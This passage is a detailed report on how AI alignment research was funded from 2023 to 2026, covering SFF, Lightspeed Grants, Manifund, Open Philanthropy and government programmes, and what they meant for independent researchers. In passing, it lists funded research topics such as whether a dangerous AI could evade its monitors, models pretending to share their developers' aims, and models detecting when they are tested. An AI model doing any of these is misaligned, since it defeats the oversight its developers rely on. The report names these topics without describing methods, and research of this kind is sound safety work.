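|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $10M | $21M | no breakdown |
| Second half of 2023, including Lightspeed | $9–21M | $21.29M | no breakdown |
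| 2024 | $5–15M | $19.86M | about 71% or more |
| 2024, safeguards built into AI hardware | $1–4M | $4.1M | all |
| 2025 | $10–20M | $34.92M | about 86% |
| 2026, all rounds | $20–40M | due in autumn 2026 | – |

Lightspeed accounted for $9.62 million (45%) of the $21.29 million in the second half of 2023. SFF's evaluators recommended $9.16 million. The remaining $2.51 million came from earlier grants that exceeded the evaluators' recommendations, including $1 million that Tallinn gave to a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on his own initiative. Tallinn was the largest funder of both programmes, so SFF waited for Lightspeed's decisions before making its own, to avoid funding the same work twice.

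SFF does not sort its grants by cause, so the AI shares are outsiders' estimates. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts AI at about $29.4 million, the midpoint between $28.2 million for organisations that clearly work mainly on AI and $30.6 million for all organisations with some AI work. A rougher tally for 2024 assigns $15.0 million of $21.1 million to AI but leaves some grants unsorted. For late 2023, the list of grants shows only that at most about 84% of the $9.16 million that SFF's own evaluators recommended went to AI, since three biosecurity groups received about $1.4 million of it.

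These shares include policy groups, journalism and campaigning as well as alignment research. Most of the growth in 2025 also came from $9.7 million in *matching pledges*, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money from other donors. Without them, the total was about $25 million, slightly more than in 2024 and much less than the $42 million of 2023. The software boosted applicants who agreed to take some of their money this way. Matching pledges suit an organisation with regular supporters better than a researcher who has never raised money from the public.

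The 2026 plan is larger, but SFF set aside $6–12 million of it for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. That left $14–28 million for the main round, where alignment projects compete. SFF planned to announce the main round's results in September and the others by the end of November.

Tallinn has usually given more than SFF expected, and all five completed rounds in the table exceeded the midpoint of the planned range. But applicants depend heavily on one man's wealth. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that both Tallinn's fortune and Dustin Moskovitz's are heavily exposed to the value of AI companies. If so, a crash in AI shares could shrink two of the field's largest funding sources at the same time.

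### Who can apply to SFF

In its 2026 guidance, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) requires independent researchers to have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor before they apply. Non-profit projects need charitable status or a sponsor that has it. Companies can apply if they are already incorporated and have a business bank account, but SFF generally supports them only in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia.

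Some independent researchers receive grants through a host organisation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists three under their own names. John Wentworth, who had lived on alignment grants since 2019, was due $258,000 and David Lorell $230,000, both through Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure. James Payor was due $210,000 through the Good Forever Foundation. These three grants made up 2% of the round. Ashgro, a charity that acts as fiscal sponsor for many small projects, was to receive money for eight more, including half of a $593,000 grant for a research programme named after someone called Eisenstat.

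The size of SFF's grants is another barrier for beginners. Only five of its nearly 90 recommendations in 2025 were for less than $50,000, whereas the LTFF's median AI safety grant was about $25,000. Someone who needs six months' living costs to try out a research idea is asking for less than SFF normally gives, and must also persuade a sponsor to take on the paperwork.

### Speculation grants

SFF can pay people quickly through *speculation grants*. It gives budgets to *speculators*, trusted individuals chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser, who can each approve grants without waiting for the round. Most recipients get the money within a month of approval. If a speculator gives a project $20,000 and the evaluators later recommend $50,000, the project receives another $30,000. If the evaluators recommend only $10,000, it keeps the $20,000 but gets nothing more. SFF tops up the speculators' budgets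 when it settles these grants in a round.

A speculation grant is also the normal way into the main round. Applicants automatically request one when they apply, and in 2026 speculators had until 6 May, two weeks after the deadline, to approve it. Evaluators can add an application that no speculator supported, but they rarely do. SFF reports that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. That figure leaves out most of the applicants who failed to get one, because their applications never reached the evaluators.

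For independent researchers who have a sponsor, the support of one speculator may therefore matter more than the evaluators' decision. In 2025 the evaluators recommended nearly 90 of the about 120 proposals that reached them. Speculators had already committed $540,000 of the $698,000 due to the three researchers listed by name, though speculation grants covered only about a fifth of the money recommended in the whole round.

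Some speculators publish their names and contact details, but others stay anonymous. An applicant can't always tell whom to approach, or whether any speculator knows enough about a narrow area of alignment to judge a proposal in it.

SFF automatically moves late applications to the next round. If the 2027 round follows the same calendar, a researcher who applied the day after the April 2026 deadline would wait about 17 months for the evaluators' decision, though a speculator could pay them in the meantime.

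### Strain on the evaluators in 2026

One of the six main-track evaluators in 2026, known to colleagues as Zach, published a long complaint, *SFF is very suboptimal*, before the results were out. SFF had told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work, but he thought the required tasks alone took much more. One task was to spend an hour glancing at 150 to 200 applications and scoring his interest in each, which allowed 18 to 24 seconds per application. The applications were so long that he believed he had not read any in full, and many evaluators relied on AI summaries.

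He also doubted that the curves always expressed what evaluators meant. One experienced colleague had drawn curves on which funding beyond $1.7 million had no value for any applicant, and redrew some after Zach objected. An evaluator from the round, who thought he might be that colleague, thought the figure had made more sense in context but agreed with the rest of the criticism. Zach expected matching pledges to cause more such errors, because SFF explained the details only at the end. Nobody follows applicants from year to year, so a researcher who did good work with one grant may have to prove it again to evaluators who don't know them.

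In his view, applicants faced an exceptionally long form and a five-month wait between the deadline and a decision. He still called the grants moderately good and guessed that they achieved over half of what a better system could with the same budget. He had not yet seen the 2026 grants, so he based this guess on past rounds and on how the process works.

Ethan, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company behind the software, replied in the comments. SFC had asked evaluators to skim all of the roughly 200 proposals but to form opinions on only 50. The software's log of every edit showed four cases in which Zach's notes had reverted or lost text. Ethan argued that a shorter form would attract more careless applications, which would take attention away from careful ones. He also pointed to the speculators, who had approved more than $8 million in April and May. This addresses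 the complaint about speed, but only for the projects they chose. One applicant, who was used to US National Institutes of Health applications that can exceed 100 pages, found SFF's form much easier.

Mowshowitz, who served in the same round, thought Zach's specific criticisms were valid but remained positive about SFF overall. He had often spent far more than 30 hours, sometimes several times as many, and still felt short of time even though he already knew many of the applicants. More than 200 applications were too many to keep in mind at once. He found more projects worth funding than in earlier years and would gladly have directed much more money than the round had.

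The number of proposals had risen by about two-thirds in a year. In 2025, SFF recommended about $286,000 per proposal evaluated. If Tallinn stays within the 2026 plan, the main round will provide at most $140,000 per proposal. The increase in proposals probably hurts little-known researchers most, because an evaluator who has only seconds for each proposal will tend to stop at a familiar name.

### Lightspeed Grants

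Habryka had tried to solve several of these problems in 2023. He had worked on grants for both the LTFF and SFF for over five years, and thought their application forms were needlessly complicated and their replies too slow. In June that year, Lightcone Infrastructure, which also runs the forum LessWrong, opened Lightspeed Grants with $5 million, most of it from Tallinn. Anyone could apply for between $5,000 and $5 million. The form was meant to take one or two hours to complete, and Lightspeed promised an answer within 60 days.

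Individuals could apply to Lightspeed without a sponsor. If a grant needed one, Lightspeed arranged it after the decision through Hack Club Bank, a service that holds money for small projects. SFF requires a sponsor's agreement before the researcher applies, so the researcher has to ask a charity for help without knowing whether there will be any money to administer. Five evaluators, none of them from the neighbouring SFF rounds, judged the Lightspeed proposals.

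Applicants in a hurry could ask for a reply within 14 days from SFF's speculators, who could spend their budgets on Lightspeed proposals. These quick grants worked less well than the main round. On 29 July, 23 days after applications closed, Lightspeed wrote to more than 200 people who had applied for both a quick decision and the main round. It said that the time for quick grants was over and that they should expect an answer in mid-August. One applicant in Nigeria heard nothing for months because the email to him bounced. Habryka later recalled that Lightspeed had answered everyone about quick grants within two weeks and had kept the main round more or less on schedule. One applicant thought the name had raised expectations too high, but praised Lightspeed for giving a clear date and handling the wait far better than the LTFF.

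More money arrived during the round, and Lightspeed reversed some rejections. It made its grants in two instalments, totalling $9.62 million. The largest change for an individual may have been a project listed as "Carey AI Safety Research", which got nothing in the first instalment and $191,000 in the second. A project on "trajectory models" also got nothing at first, then $52,000. It was apparently by the same Joseph Bloom whom the LTFF had paid for six months' work on a similar subject.

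The Survival and Flourishing Fund published the full list, and many entries are named after one person. By a rough count, 21 combine a surname with a title suggesting technical AI safety research or training for it. They range from $1,000 for interpretability tools to $266,000 for "Payor Alignment Research", with a median of $52,000 and a total of about $1.6 million. Some of these people may have had university posts or shared the money with a team, and the count leaves out projects with vaguer titles. The total was nearly as much as the LTFF was then recommending in three months for all its causes.

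Some of Tallinn's money also reached individuals through other funds. In the second half of 2023, the LTFF received about $198,000 from Lightspeed and $564,000 from SFF. SFF gave the ARM Fund $530,000 in 2024. Neither the LTFF nor the ARM Fund appears in the published list for 2025.

### Why Lightspeed ran only once

Habryka explained in a later forum discussion that Lightspeed could not pay for its own running costs. It had paid five evaluators $20,000 each, a total of $100,000. The round also took about eight months of Lightcone's staff time, much of it his own. He drew no salary but valued his time to the organisation at around $700,000 a year. He thought Lightcone would need about $500,000 a year to keep running rounds, roughly 5% of what Lightspeed had given away. That estimate depends a good deal on how he valued his time, but even a much lower figure would have required a donor willing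 to pay for administration.

No such donor came forward. Open Philanthropy told Lightcone that it would support only its work on LessWrong, and soon stopped supporting that too. FTX was also suing Lightcone, and Habryka said the lawsuit fit poorly with distributing millions of dollars. He was interested in reviving the programme but unsure he could sustain it. When he returned with Lightcone Commons in 2026, he charged funders 5% on top of their grants, with 2% going to the evaluators and 3% to the platform. On a round the size of Lightspeed's, that would bring in about $480,000.

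The programme therefore closed for reasons largely unrelated to its applicants. It had received enough good proposals to spend almost twice its original budget. Its end affected independent researchers because Tallinn's largest grants again went mainly to people backed by a charity or company.

### Public regranting at Manifund

Manifund, a charity that hosts funding proposals on a public website, offered a way around the sponsor rule. It has run a regranting programme since 2023. Unlike the FTX Future Fund, Manifund names its regrantors, and they explain their grants on the proposal's page, where other users can comment and add money. In 2024, SFF gave Manifund $90,000 for its general work.

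The proposals on Manifund are much more varied than SFF's recipients. In 2024 the site listed requests for help translating an AI alignment course into Brazilian Portuguese and for money to support one person's software projects and general career development. Five teenagers proposed to build a circuit board and a machine-learning model for reading brain signals. Established organisations also used the site, including Apart Research, which trains new AI safety researchers. A listing is only a request, and many of these ideas had little to do with alignment.

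A regrantor who already knows an applicant's work can decide alone, without a committee or a funding round. Manifund then has to check that the grant is legal and charitable. This process suits a researcher who needs a few months' living costs or computing power, because a regrantor who knows the person can skip much of the investigation that makes small grants expensive for a foundation.

The same reliance on personal knowledge leaves others out. Regrantors tend to hear about former colleagues, students and people at the same conferences, so someone in Lagos or São Paulo without such contacts may post a good proposal that no regrantor reads. That person can at least see on a public page who has money and what each regrantor has supported before. Future funders and employers can also see the proposal there, even if it goes unfunded. Regrantors have a limited budget and usually another job,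 so a request may go unanswered because they disliked the idea, had spent their money or never saw it.

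## Open Philanthropy drops some areas and expands others, 2024 to 2026

In June 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, announced that it would stop funding some kinds of work that Open Philanthropy had been recommending. It did not name alignment research among them, and Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety grew severalfold over the next two years. But Oliver Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and gives several researchers a place to work, lost all of Open Philanthropy's support.

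### What Good Ventures announced

Good Ventures planned to leave "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its yearly grants and less than 10% of any one focus area. It had already told the grantees immediately affected. By default, it would take on no new causes for the time being. It said that it had expanded quickly and that each new subject took more of its leaders' time than planned. Its leaders wanted fewer strategies, and ones they believed in more strongly. Good Ventures stressed that it had made the decision itself, without Open Philanthropy's staff, and that this did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

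The announcement did not list the dropped areas. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, gave one example, research into whether digital minds might deserve moral consideration, which his staff had hoped to take up. Readers added others they had heard of, including the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp. Habryka added work related to the *rationality community*, the people around LessWrong who try to improve how they reason and who took an early interest in the dangers of AI.

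Berger also warned that, beyond any list of dropped areas, Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for grants likely to take up Good Ventures' limited attention, so its staff would have less freedom. Habryka argued that staff could no longer make a non-trivial share of the grants they thought most valuable, which he called a huge change. Berger agreed that the share was non-trivial but said that whether the change was huge was a matter of judgement.

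### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz answered questions in the online discussion that followed, where many participants concluded that he was protecting his reputation. He at first agreed with a comment along those lines, then withdrew his agreement because he thought people were misreading it. He wrote that bad publicity was one drawback, but that he also had to consider energy, attention, stress and political influence, which limited him more than money did.

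One of Moskovitz's examples came from San Francisco. In 2019 his foundation gave money for unrelated work to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, the city's controversial district attorney. Local critics held Moskovitz responsible for Boudin, though he had not voted for him. Moskovitz had once suggested endowing an independent organisation to make the more unusual grants, but his team persuaded him that critics would blame him for those too. Independent researchers often depend on this kind of intermediary for funding, so his reasoning matters to them even when he has no objection to their work.

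He was blunter about the rationality community, objecting to its habit of judging a person's ideas separately from their other opinions, which he thought made room for people with fringe views. He had tried to handle this grant by grant, but could not predict which grants he would regret, and he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to let its staff choose, so he made a broad cut. He accepted that this might leave good opportunities unfunded, and wrote that he no longer wanted to be responsible for that community even if supporting it did good on balance. He also wrote that AI safety deserved more of his attention and that he would still fund a lot of "weird" things.

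Good Ventures later relaxed part of the policy. In October 2025 Berger reported that it would again consider work on digital minds, and would look case by case at a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and at some research on humanity's long-term prospects. He did not mention the rationality community.

### What happened to Lightcone

In *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024), an appeal for donations, Habryka wrote that Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund his organisation, Lightcone. Open Philanthropy could not use Good Ventures' money for a project that did almost any rationality community building, even if this was a small part of its work and the rest justified a grant. Habryka found the exact limits confusing and thought Open Philanthropy was still working them out. He believed that most of its AI safety staff still considered LessWrong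 well worth funding.

Habryka was asking readers for about $3 million and had an obvious interest in showing that Lightcone had lost its funders for reasons unrelated to its quality. Rufus Pollock pointed out in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us about the effective altruism community's ecosystem and funding* that Habryka's account is much more explicit than the foundation's own statement, but he was quoting Habryka and had no separate evidence. Moskovitz's own comments are better support, because they describe a broad exclusion made for the reasons Habryka gives.

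The cut was also only part of Lightcone's funding problem. By Habryka's rough estimate, the FTX Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) each supplied a third of its money in 2022. Lightcone had since lost the first two sources. Tallinn had helped it pay a settlement to FTX's bankruptcy estate, and in return planned to withhold half of any future SFF grants until he had kept back $1.29 million. That left a sixth of the old income. On these figures, Good Ventures' decision accounts for 40% of the loss and FTX's collapse, including the effect of the settlement, for the other 60%. By late 2024 Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank.

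### How the cut could reach other researchers

A researcher can work on a subject that Good Ventures is willing to fund but depend on a host organization that it won't fund. Habryka listed John Wentworth and David Lorell among six people permanently supported at Lighthaven, Lightcone's campus in Berkeley. Under the rule he described, Open Philanthropy could not have used Good Ventures' money to pay them through Lightcone, whatever it thought of their research. Neither is known to have lost a grant because of this rule, and SFF supported both of them through Lightcone in 2025.

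LessWrong and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, matter to a much larger group. Habryka believed that most of the good alignment research on LessWrong appeared nowhere else. Closing the sites would have hurt unknown researchers most, because their posts there often took the place of references. The threat of closure was real, but Lightcone kept LessWrong open.

Physical workspace is a weaker example because Lightcone notified users that it was closing shared offices used by alignment researchers in 2023, a year before Good Ventures' announcement (*Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*). Lighthaven stayed open, and Habryka expected $2.6 million in event income to cover its upkeep and interest in 2025.

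The decision may also have made grantmakers more cautious than it required. Habryka told Moskovitz that it had discouraged Open Philanthropy's staff. Moskovitz took Habryka's word for this, said he had not intended it and offered to reduce the effect if he could. Other funds that took Good Ventures' money had a similar reason for caution, since Moskovitz felt responsible for whatever they did with it, but there is less sign that they became more cautious. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had begun to loosen its ties with Open Philanthropy under the 2023 matching arrangement, and in 2026 Habryka wrote in *Lightcone Commons* that the LTFF and the ARM Fund were open to supporting rationality community building.

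Finally, the cut gave every grantee a reason to doubt renewal. Good Ventures had ended support for work that it said was still valuable, so doing well with one grant did not guarantee another. Losing a grant would force a researcher living on a six-month stipend to find other work, though it might hardly affect a salaried employee of a large charity. This is an inference from how stipends work. The documented losses are those of organisations such as Lightcone, and no comparable account shows an individual alignment researcher losing a renewal because of the 2024 decision.

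### The 2025 call for technical research

Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety came to $46 million in 2024. About $25 million paid for tests of what AI agents can do, according to Berger (2025) in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. Most independent researchers worked on other topics. In *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, the LTFF described itself as the most obvious, and sometimes the only, place to apply for funding for a significant part of technical safety research.

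This changed on 6 February 2025, when Jake Mendel and two colleagues invited applications in *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* (2025). They planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months, with substantially more available if there were enough good proposals. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) divided the field into 21 areas, marked eight as favourites, and warned that proposals in three would have to meet a high standard.

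| Group of research areas | Areas | Favourites | High bar | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking and stress-testing models | 5 | 4 | 0 | Testing whether a dangerous AI could evade its monitors |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 | Finding out when a model pretends to share its developers' aims |
| Making models transparent | 7 | 1 | 1 | Using a model's internal activity to catch harmful actions |
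| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 | Estimating the chance of very rare failures |
| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 | Entirely new plans for aligning superintelligent systems |

The three areas with a high bar were new model designs that were easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. Open Philanthropy advised applicants to avoid these areas if they had a choice. It also wanted every project either to study large language models or to produce insights that could plausibly apply to them.

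This favoured some independent researchers over others. An interpretability researcher such as Joseph Bloom would have found several suitable areas. Wentworth's theory of how minds form concepts fits best under conceptual work or moonshots. Open Philanthropy said that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators already knew, and that it was not meant to rank them by importance.

Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest and could expect a reply within two weeks. Those invited then sent a full proposal, ideally within six weeks, and Open Philanthropy aimed to decide about two months after that. For small grants, it would usually need only the proposal and a short video call. The whole process could take about four months, or three if the applicant wrote the proposal quickly, but the LTFF had typically replied sooner than that.

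Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. They could cover computing, a new laboratory or organisation, or the salaries of a project's leader and collaborators for six months to two years. Graduate students could apply, and the general terms did not require an employer or a university post. The usual minimum was still awkward for people used to LTFF stipends, because a six-month stipend of $42,000 would fall just below it, though a full year at that rate would exceed it. Open Philanthropy said it would consider grants of other sizes, including quick grants for access to AI models.

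The call closed to new applicants on 15 April, although late submissions were accepted until July under a higher standard. An independent researcher whose grant ended that autumn could not rely on the call being open.

In March 2026 Berger reported that giving for technical safety had more than tripled, to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says the call helped bring this about, but does not separate the call's grants from the rest or say how many went to individuals. The average grant was at most about $785,000. An applicant can learn little from this average, because a mix of 100 grants of $100,000 and 100 of $1.47 million would produce the same figure.

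Berger explained that more capable AI had made safety experiments more productive. He wrote that the main shortage was now of money and skilled people rather than useful research directions. To make decisions faster, Open Philanthropy also changed how it approved grants under the call.

### Money for changing career

People who wanted to enter the field could apply to another programme, Career Development and Transition Funding, which the call recommended to individuals at any career stage. Coefficient Giving still listed this funding among its opportunities in 2026, along with fellowships and scholarships. Jay Bailey, whose retraining the LTFF had paid for, would have been an obvious candidate, more so than Wentworth, who had already changed career and wanted to keep working independently.

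Separate *Capacity-building grants for AI risk* supported projects that build society's ability to deal with advanced AI. An independent researcher might qualify by training others or organising events, but that work takes time away from research.

Much of the support for new researchers went through mentorship programmes. The largest success Berger described was MATS, where his wife works. Open Philanthropy first gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a student-run side project. Its first cohort had five fellows, and by 2026 it was running several cohorts a year of around 100 people. MATS reported that over 80% of its former participants worked full-time in AI safety and security.

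MATS offers beginners a mentor, colleagues and a way to prove their ability, all of which the LTFF had struggled to provide with a stipend. But MATS admitted only 4–7% of applicants. The LTFF had accepted about a fifth even in its leanest months, though its applicants were a different group and wanted funding for many purposes besides retraining. People whom no programme had chosen therefore still needed grants, even when good programmes existed.

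### Coefficient Giving's growth

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, explaining that it had moved from working mainly with one philanthropic partner to advising several (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Donors other than Good Ventures provided about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024 and roughly a fifth in 2025, or more than $200 million of a total of over $1 billion. It still depended on Moskovitz and Tuna, but it now had some money that wasn't subject to their preferences.

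Open Philanthropy's spending on AI rose much faster than its total spending. The figures below, from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), also include security and *fieldbuilding* (work such as training and career support).

| Year | Technical AI safety | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $46M | $168M |
| 2025 | $157M | $351M |
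| 2026 | not yet reported | on track for over $1B |

In August 2026, Open Philanthropy committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Six months earlier, Berger had warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. Some of the commitments cover several years. Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the technology, $68 million over three. Grantees will therefore spend less in 2026 than the total committed.

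An outside tally of AI safety funders puts Coefficient Giving's AI-related grants at about $400 million in 2025 and a projected $1 billion or so in 2026. The 2025 figure comes from 226 grants published by two of the organisation's funds, so it covers a different set of work from the $351 million. The count of 226 is probably too low, because Berger reports more than 200 grants for technical safety alone, which would leave hardly any for policy and fieldbuilding. According to his earlier letter, the public database generally left out grants paid for by other donors, which may partly explain the gap.

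These figures don't show how much money reached independent researchers. If 1% of the 2025 total had gone to them in grants of $70,000, it would have supported about 50 people. The same share in 2026 would support more than 140. An applicant's prospects depend on that share, which could easily fall unnoticed while the total rises.

### Whether the funder gave up on unconventional work

Some evidence suggests that Open Philanthropy abandoned independent researchers with unusual ideas. Moskovitz excluded a community that many of them belonged to, and said he would do so even if funding it did good. Berger conceded that the restrictions would rule out some of his staff's best grants. The 2025 call set a high bar for conceptual research and new theories of alignment, work that a person can do with little more than living expenses. During 2025 Coefficient Giving also lost Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra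 and Joe Carlsmith, three of its longest-serving specialists in big-picture questions about AI. Berger was glad that other organisations now did such work, but said he needed new researchers to turn it into plans for grants.

The largest grants of 2026 went to institutions. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and an initial $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. It advised newcomers to take introductory courses and people ready for full-time work to look for jobs with its grantees. Its *Project Tailwind* called for people to found ambitious AI safety initiatives. Coefficient Giving did not suggest independent research on a personal grant, though its career-transition programme remained available.

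Most of this also fits a simpler explanation, that Coefficient Giving preferred research its staff could assess quickly and organisations that could use a lot of money. It says staff time is the main limit on its work. A recruitment post from its AI teams, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, argues that most of the money waiting to enter the field depends on a tiny number of advisers. The arithmetic supports this, although a post meant to attract applicants may exaggerate the job's importance. The $160 million for Resolution would pay for 3,200 grants of $50,000. Assessing them, at only five hours each, would keep eight people busy for a year.

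Regranting could avoid this. Berger was willing to use it where he saw a distinctive case, but doubted that moving grantmakers from his payroll to a grantee's would save much. He preferred to help create organisations that could absorb more money later, even though they took more work at the start. He also warned his staff against treating grantees like subcontractors for a strategy the staff had already chosen. He gave the example of MATS, an unpromising candidate for a large grant in 2019, which funders following such a policy could have overlooked.

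The preference for work that can grow explains far more of the change in funding than Moskovitz's unwillingness to be held responsible for a community. Good Ventures said its cuts came to less than 5% of its giving, while technical safety grants, which people without an employer could apply for, more than tripled in one year. But Moskovitz's unwillingness is why Lightcone was excluded. Open Philanthropy's staff knew this established organisation well and, by Habryka's account, still wanted to fund it, so hiring more grantmakers would not have lifted the exclusion. In 2026, Moskovitz nonetheless tentatively offered about $5 million to a grant round that Habryka was running, which accepted applications from individuals.

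## Government, foundation and company grant programmes, 2023 to 2026

Governments, science foundations and AI companies also began funding alignment research in these years, but most preferred to pay organisations. An independent researcher could usually receive the money only through a *host*, a university, charity or company that signed the grant agreement. The main exceptions were an early programme at OpenAI, the British research agency ARIA, and the Foresight Institute, a non-profit with hubs in San Francisco and Berlin.

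| Programme | Opened | Budget | Usual award | Open to someone without an institution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Science Foundation, safe learning | 2023 | $20M | up to $1.5M | No |
| OpenAI, fast grants | December 2023 | $10M | $100,000–$2M | Yes |
| ARIA, theory for Safeguarded AI | April 2024 | up to £3.5M in first year | about £220,000–£350,000 | Yes |
| Schmidt Sciences, AI safety | 2025 | $10M | about $370,000 | Mainly for academics |
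| UK Alignment Project | July 2025 | £27M | £50,000–£1M | Only through a host |
| Foresight Institute, 2026 call | 2026 | – | $30,000–$100,000 | Yes, preferably in person |
| Thinking Machines Lab | August 2026 | – | up to $50,000 in credits | Open invitation, but no cash |

### Two early American programmes

In early 2023, the US National Science Foundation opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme for research on how to guarantee that machine-learning systems behave safely. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures helped to fund it. Universities and non-profit research organisations could apply, but an unaffiliated researcher could take part only by working for one of the recipients. The foundation announced the first $10.9 million of awards in October 2023, took a second set of proposals in January 2024, and then closed the programme.

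OpenAI's fast grants were easier to qualify for. In December 2023 the company offered $10 million, part of it from the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, for research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Individuals, academic laboratories and non-profits could apply without previous work in alignment. The smallest grant was still four times the median AI safety grant of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved the team behind the grants after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and it did not repeat the programme.

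### ARIA's grants for mathematical safety

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a public body that funds ambitious research with unusual freedom from ministers. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use mathematical proofs and models of the world to check what other AI systems do. The first call for proposals, in April 2024, was for research on the theory behind the gatekeeper. It offered up to £3.5 million in the first year for 10 to 16 awards, and individuals could apply, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* (2024).

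ARIA funded at least 17 theory projects, and its *Funded projects* lists the leaders of two of them, David Corfield and Matteo Capucci, as independent researchers. Both projects use category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, so a typical newcomer to alignment could not have proposed them. Vanessa Kosoy, whose stipend the LTFF had once partly funded, led a third project through a small organisation, the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience.

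ARIA has a separate grant agreement for individuals who work outside any organisation. A self-employed person who sells goods or services may count as an "enterprise" under British subsidy law and would then need a different agreement. Most applicants must do more than half of the work in Britain, measured by both cost and staff time. ARIA makes exceptions where it thinks work abroad will strengthen a programme, and its theory projects include teams in Pisa and Tallinn.

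In late 2025 ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was about to choose a team to develop machine-learning methods for the gatekeeper. Shortly before applications closed, the programme's director told colleagues that he would probably reject every applicant, because he now expected ordinary commercial progress to supply many of the abilities he had planned to fund. A colleague suggested stopping at once (ARIA, 2025). ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for this work into software tools for writing and checking proofs (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*).

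ARIA's 2026 open call offers cybersecurity teams £2.5–3.5 million each, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. These grants are far too large for one person. A specialist in formal proofs might still join a team through ARIA's website for finding partners, but the agency expects to fund only a few teams.

### Schmidt Sciences and the first British safety grants

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, made 27 grants for basic research on AI safety in 2025, totalling $10 million and averaging about $370,000 each. An outside estimate puts its spending for 2026 at around $20 million. The foundation concentrates on academic research, so an alignment researcher would normally benefit by joining a laboratory it funds.

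The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, began by funding 20 projects on the wider effects of AI on society and infrastructure. In March 2025 it opened the Challenge Fund, which offered grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for work on AI misuse, safeguards and other security problems. Only researchers at universities and non-profits are eligible, according to UK AISI's *Grants*. The institute's next programme was much larger, and its stated terms were more favourable to people working alone.

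### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million from a coalition that included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Projects had to address either how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, or how to design systems that don't attempt them.

For the first stage, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asks for up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned results and timetable, and 200 on the budget, together with five earlier pieces of research. Each proposal had to satisfy staff that it was relevant, feasible, original and useful in practice, and that the team could carry it out. Shortlisted applicants then spent about a month improving their plans with a specialist at the institute. A separate panel made the final decision,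 and the specialist had no say in it.

According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

| Stage | Proposals | Share of previous stage | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 800+ | – | 100% |
| Shortlisted | 101 | at most 12.6% | at most 12.6% |
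| Funded | 60 | 59.4% | at most 7.5% |

Even in its leanest period, the LTFF's acceptance rate was more than twice the Alignment Project's. This shows that the British programme was no easy substitute, although the two funds attracted different people, so the same researcher would not necessarily have had half the chance there. Almost nine in ten of the programme's applicants did not reach the shortlist, but those who reached it had good odds.

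The number of awards also depended on fundraising during the round. Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, wrote publicly that about 100 of the applications were very promising and that he was £13–17 million short. He appealed for new funders, and OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government and several others added £12 million. This brought the total to £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth. The average award works out at £450,000 (roughly $600,000), about sixteen times the LTFF's average in 2022 and early 2023.

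Much of the money went to well-established researchers. One award funds LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, to build an AI system that judges how reliable information is and has as few goals of its own as possible. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are applying the economics of incentives to AI, including what changes when designers can make an AI system forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make the outcome of training easier to predict. In Germany, an award pays five researchers for two years to study whether models can detect when they are being tested, according to the ELLIS Institute (2026). Applications came from 42 countries, but the winning projects are in only eight, according to the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

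### Who could apply without an employer

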